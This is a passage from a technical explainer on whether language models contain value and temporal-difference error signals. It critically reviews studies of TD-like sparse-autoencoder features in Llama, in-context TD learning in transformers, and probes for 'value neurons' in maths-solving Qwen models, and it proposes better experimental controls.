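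But this curve doesn't show the chance of success, because $V^*$ also includes the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, $\beta = 1$, and a certain token raises the reference model's chance of success from 50% to 90%. The best policy makes this token 1.37 times as likely as the reference model does, which gives an advantage of 0.31. But the reference model's chance of success rises by 0.40, and the best policy's by 0.23, from 73% to 96%.

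The argument also assumes that training has reached the best policy and that people's choices depend on the total reward in the way DPO assumes. Without these conditions, the claim has little content, because any model that can produce the same tokens as its reference model is the best policy for some reward, namely the one that equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at each token. Every such model is therefore a Q-function for some reward, but that reward may not match what people preferred. One could test whether it does by cutting responses at points where the curve rises or falls sharply, letting the model finish each one many times, and asking people to judge the results.

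## Value and TD signals inside pretrained language models

A language model trained only to predict the next token has no critic and is not trained to estimate reward, but researchers have found activations in such models that resemble values and TD errors. One reason to expect them is that text describes many attempts that succeed or fail, and what comes next often depends on how an attempt is going. If a prompt records someone learning a game by trial and error, a model that tracks which moves have worked will predict the next move better than one that doesn't.

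Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, suggest another reason: a capable model may carry information about value because its policy implicitly depends on it. They base this on the equation from the last section that links an optimal policy's log-probabilities to $Q^* - V^*$, and they offer it as motivation, not proof. Their main experiment tries to read the value of the prompt itself, but when the only reward comes at the end, the policy doesn't determine that value, only how $V^*$ changes after the prompt.

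### Decoding, computing and using a value

If a researcher finds a feature that rises and falls with the TD error of a game described in the prompt, that finding could support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity can be decoded | A probe can predict it from the activations | Accuracy on new data, beyond what simpler quantities achieve |
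| The model computes it | The model derives it from its ingredients | The activation changes correctly when each ingredient changes |
| The model uses it | Later computation treats the activation as that quantity | Changing the activation changes the output as a change in the quantity would |

Changing the scores of earlier games in a prompt can test whether a model computes a TD error. Suppose the last game ended with 5 points. If the same moves always earned 3 points in earlier games, a learner that expects 3 has a TD error of +2. If they always earned 8, the error is −3. A feature that only tracks the last game's score would have the same activation in both prompts.

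A probe can decode a quantity that no later layer uses, like the wall colour in the earlier probing example. An activation can also be essential to the output for reasons unrelated to the quantity the probe decodes from it.

### TD-like features in Llama

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3 70B, a language model with 80 layers, or blocks. The model's weights stayed fixed, so anything it learned about a task came from the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

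At each token, every block passes on a vector of 8,192 numbers, the residual stream. To find readable features in this vector $h$, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite it as a small number of active features $z$ and then reconstruct it as $\tilde h$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \tilde h \rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert z \rVert_1^2$$

where the second term pushes most features to zero. They trained a separate autoencoder for each block and task, which left at most a few dozen active features. They then looked for the features that correlated best with the values and TD errors of a simulated learner.

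In the Two-Step Task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose again and received points. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes, and the choices in the first seven episodes of each run were random. Llama 70B scored well above chance and often found the best policy, while Llama 8B did no better than chance.

A Q-learning model predicted Llama's choices better than a myopic model, which ignores future rewards. The gap in log-likelihood averaged 1.35 per run, so a typical run was about four times as likely under Q-learning. A model that repeated earlier choices did worse than chance.

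The two learners differ most clearly on the first move. Suppose a learner with all its estimates at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1 earns 9 points by going right from the apple. Its estimate for that action becomes 0.9. The next time it moves to the apple, it earns nothing, but its TD error is about 0.89 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the myopic learner's error is 0.

In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning agents in a 5×5 grid, where reaching the goal earned +1 and any other step earned −1. Llama predicted the same moves better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones, so the model was using the rewards.

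The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 words, arranged as three communities with few links between them, and predicted the next word. Each word had four possible successors, so the best achievable accuracy was 25%. The researchers compared Llama's features with a successor representation learned by TD and with a table of transition counts.

| Task | Best correlation with TD error | Competing signals | Effect of switching off the TD feature |
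|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Step | 0.58, in block 34 | myopic errors | lower scores, and choices less like Q-learning |
| Grid | at least 0.75 for each of four features | myopic errors, and errors of an agent given random rewards | clearly worse prediction of moves |
| Word graph | 0.60 | surprise under the transition counts, 0.18 | accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

Demircan and colleagues switched off a feature by setting it to 0 and replacing the block's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They switched off four features in four blocks in the grid task. Switching off the features least correlated with the TD error had little effect in the first two tasks, so reconstruction error alone doesn't explain the damage. Multiplying the Two-Step feature by −10 also weakened the correlations of later features with both Q-values and TD errors.

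### How strong the evidence is

These experiments give good evidence that TD signals can be decoded from Llama's activations, and some evidence that Llama uses them. The best Two-Step feature has a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, so the two share about a third of their variance. The researchers averaged that error over the last four transitions, partly because this fitted Llama's behaviour and activations well.

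TD errors also tend to shrink as a learner improves, so a feature that only tracks prompt length could match them fairly closely. The competing signals do not include elapsed time. The Two-Step data partly address this concern because the rewards or transitions changed halfway through some runs. In the runs that Demircan and colleagues plot, the feature jumped after the change, as the TD error did.

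A reviewer suggested that Llama might simply look up what it did in its best episode so far. In the small grid, this rule predicted moves about as well as Llama did. But in a 7×7 grid with random starting points, the rule stayed near chance while Llama kept improving. In both grids, Llama's features correlated better with Q-values than with the rule's values.

This makes simple look-up unlikely, but it doesn't show that Llama uses TD learning. The prompt gives the agent's coordinates, so once the goal's location has appeared in the context, Llama could compute the distance to it and predict good moves from new positions. Distance also largely determines the correct action values, because each extra step adds a reward of −1.

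The word-graph comparison has a similar weakness. The successor representation describes which words tend to occur near each other, and a model could estimate this by counting over several steps without computing a TD error. The TD error for each word also contains a 1 whenever a transition starts from that word, so a feature that only identifies the word could correlate with the error.

The interventions show that the features matter, but the controls did not account for how much each feature contributes to the residual stream. A feature that barely correlates with the TD error may also be barely active, so switching it off would change little. A fairer control would remove a feature that is unrelated to the TD error but contributes just as much.

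Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, but they report no interventions on these models. Both models' features correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's, even though both models did worse than Llama on the Two-Step Task and Q-learning predicted their choices less well. This suggests that a model can contain TD-like features without using them to choose well.

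### TD learning in a forward pass

A transformer can run TD learning without changing its weights. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) prove this by constructing one with linear attention, which omits the usual softmax. Each past step is an input column containing the features $\phi_j$ of a state, the discounted features $\gamma\phi_{j+1}$ of the next state, and the reward $R_{j+1}$. A final column contains the features of the state to evaluate.

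With the right weights, each layer changes only the bottom row, where the rewards start. After $l$ layers, the bottom entry for step $j$ is the TD error

$$\delta_j^{(l)} = R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j$$

and the next layer has the effect of the update

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{1}{n}\, C_l \sum_j \delta_j^{(l)} \phi_j$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and the matrix $C_l$ sets the learning rate. The vector $w_l$ isn't stored anywhere. It describes the value estimates implied by the activations, and the final column ends up with minus the estimated value.

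In the three-state chain with rewards 0, 0 and 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose each state has its own feature and the effective learning rate is 1. Each layer then carries the reward one step back, so the values are 0, 0 and 10 after one layer, 0, 9 and 10 after two, and 8.1, 9 and 10 after three.

Such weights can also emerge from training. Wang and colleagues trained transformers to estimate values on many random tasks, and training consistently produced weights that implement TD, although the architecture can also implement other methods, such as residual minimization. One 15-layer transformer, tested on 300 random tasks, became more accurate as its context grew. The theory of why training finds TD covers only a single layer. It shows that the TD weights belong to a set that training doesn't leave once it enters, but not that training always reaches this set.

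Unlike this construction, Llama reads ordinary text instead of prepared columns, uses softmax attention, and learned to predict tokens instead of values. Llama also had to choose actions in the Two-Step Task, while the construction evaluates a fixed policy. Wang and colleagues' transformer repeats its updates from layer to layer, whereas the simulated learner that Demircan and colleagues compared with Llama updates its estimates as the game proceeds.

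If Llama learned layer by layer, values of states next to a reward should become accurate in earlier blocks than values of states further away. Demircan and colleagues found that value-like features build up gradually over the blocks, which is consistent with layer-by-layer learning but also with many other computations. They say they don't yet know which circuits produce these features.

### Value neurons

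Xu and colleagues looked for value information in language models that solve maths problems. Most of their experiments use Qwen models tuned with reinforcement learning after next-token pretraining. They trained a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the activations of one layer of the language model. They trained it using TD, with a final reward of 1 or 0.

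Xu and colleagues then kept only the probe inputs with the largest weights. Predictions at the end of the prompt stayed about as accurate when the probe used less than 1% of the residual stream's coordinates. They call these coordinates value neurons.

This shows that a few coordinates are enough to estimate the chance of success, but many others may carry overlapping information, since that chance is a single number. Training new probes on equally large random sets of coordinates would show whether the selected ones are unusually informative.

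To test whether the model needs them, the researchers set 1% of coordinates to zero in one layer at a time. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for a 7B model that originally scored 75.2%. "Largest weights" and Wanda are two other ways to select important coordinates.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
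| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

Zeroing coordinates selected by a next-token probe did not hurt performance. In layer 2, zeroing the value neurons also cut accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8% and on ARC science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little, from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

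The model clearly depends on the selected coordinates, but it is much less clear that this is because they represent value. Losing an estimate of success might make a model give up too early or stop checking its work, but it isn't obvious why it should reduce accuracy to 1.2%. A drop that large could mean that the model no longer produces coherent text. The results for Wanda in layer 3 also show that removing coordinates selected without reference to reward can severely impair the model.

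Xu and colleagues name two confounds. Probes trained on different responses might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The overlap matters because setting a coordinate to zero is a drastic change if it normally stays near 40. In layer 2, they also zeroed coordinates selected by four methods that look for extreme or influential activations and weights. The most damaging of these selections lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes the second confound less likely in that layer but doesn't exclude it in layers 3 to 5, where zeroing the value neurons did more damage.

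When Xu and colleagues kept 1% of coordinates, the base model and its two tuned versions shared about 44% of them, compared with 1% expected by chance. They take this overlap as evidence that value information exists before reinforcement learning. However, coordinates with large activations would probably also survive tuning, so the overlap doesn't show whether the selected coordinates carry value information or just have large activations.

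Xu and colleagues claim causal evidence in the abstract, but in the section on interventions they call the interventions preliminary and not conclusive. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

### Controls for the zeroing experiments

A better control would compare the value neurons with random sets that have the same number of coordinates and the same typical activation size. Fujisawa and Kondo used a similar control in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They found features specific to a version of Qwen3-4B tuned on maths with GRPO, and these features reappeared across random seeds. But in 100 paired tests, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of removing random features of matched magnitude. A test of this size could miss a small effect, but the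 result shows that a reproducible feature isn't necessarily one the model needs.

Replacing each coordinate with its average instead of zero would remove its variation while keeping the model closer to its normal state. Researchers could check whether the selection is stable by training several probes on separate sets of responses and zeroing only the coordinates that all of them select.

The factual-recall test needs repeating in layers 3 to 5, because it covers only the layer where editing the value neurons reduced MATH500 accuracy the least. It also compares short answers with long ones. If the edit gives every token a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 5-token answer stays correct 99.5% of the time and a 500-token solution only 61%. Testing the edited model on copying or translating a long passage would show whether the edit damages long outputs in general.

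None of these controls shows that the model uses the activations as an estimate of value. To test that, a researcher could shift the activations in either direction along the axis that changes the probe's estimate, as in the earlier test for concepts, and measure behaviour that should depend on expected success. For example, lowering the estimate might make the model more likely to abandon its current approach, even when the approach is sound.

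### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues also looked for TD errors, in coordinates they named dopamine neurons after the brain cells mentioned earlier. They divided each solution into paragraphs and used rollouts to estimate the chance of success at each boundary. Because $\gamma$ is almost 1, the TD error for a paragraph is essentially the change in this estimate from the start of the paragraph to its end. A second probe learned to predict this error from the activations averaged over the paragraph. These targets are better than the value probe's because they come from measured outcomes rather than the probe's own estimates.

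The researchers trained and evaluated the probe only on paragraphs where the measured change exceeded 0.3. At this threshold, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 over the layers of the 7B model, compared with 0.15 at a threshold of 0.1. The probe therefore gives little information about the small changes that make up most of a solution. Selecting large measured changes also selects large measurement errors, which can occur when each estimate comes from only a few rollouts.

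One coordinate in layer 5 peaked when solutions made unexpected progress and dipped when they went wrong. These peaks and dips come from selected examples and, like the critics' value curves, could reflect wording that often accompanies progress. The researchers also normalised each activation by its average over the whole response, so the normalised activation for an early paragraph depends partly on later text.

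When Xu and colleagues zeroed 20% of an earlier layer's coordinates, chosen as its top value neurons, the peaks and dips moved. Zeroing a random 20% had little effect. They conclude that the two kinds of neuron form one system. But zeroing just 1% of value neurons had already badly damaged a smaller model, so zeroing 20% would be expected to disrupt later layers whatever the coordinates represent.

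When the probe chose among four candidates at each paragraph, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for random selection and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. This is evidence that the activations contain information about progress. An outside program made the selection, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses that information.

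### Confidence, difficulty and value

Other recent probes predict a model's success from its activations. As Xu and colleagues describe it, *No Answer Needed* (2025) trains linear probes to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise reasoning that leads to a correct answer. The value probe's design comes from *The LLM Already Knows* (2025), which estimates how difficult a model finds a question.

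Xu and colleagues compared several ways of predicting, before a model has written anything, whether it will answer a question correctly. They tested four models on two benchmarks and report the AUC, which is the probability that a question the model will get right scores higher than one it will get wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Question length | 0.62 |
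| Linear probe on all coordinates | 0.60 |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the most likely first token | 0.48 |

The value neurons have the best average, but question length beats the linear probe and, for the smallest model, beats the value neurons on both benchmarks. The researchers used the best pruning level for the value neurons, which favours that method. If they held out a fifth of MATH500, as their settings suggest, each AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05.

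The terms "confidence", "difficulty" and "value" are easy to confuse here because they can coincide at the start. Before the first token, the value is the model's success rate on the question. This is one minus the question's difficulty for that model, and a well-calibrated model asked for its confidence would give the same number. They separate once the model starts writing, as in this invented example:

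| Point in one response | Difficulty for this model | Value | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After finding the key idea | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| After an error it rarely corrects | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| After a wrong final answer | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |

A question's difficulty stays the same while the model answers it, but value depends on the expected outcome from each point in the answer. The model's stated confidence may not reflect an error in the answer at all. Even at the start, the model's value can differ from difficulty measured across people or other models.

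The main value-neuron result therefore doesn't show whether the probe estimates value or difficulty. On another maths benchmark, the AUC at the end of a response was mostly above 0.8, so the probe may gain information as the solution develops. But these AUCs are also calculated across different questions, and a finished response contains other clues, such as its length.

Comparing several responses to the same question would remove the effect of question difficulty. A probe that uses only information about the question would score 0.5 on this comparison, while one that tracks value should give higher estimates to the responses that are going better. Xu and colleagues have rollout estimates at each paragraph boundary from their work on the dopamine probe, and could compare the value probe's estimates with those directly.
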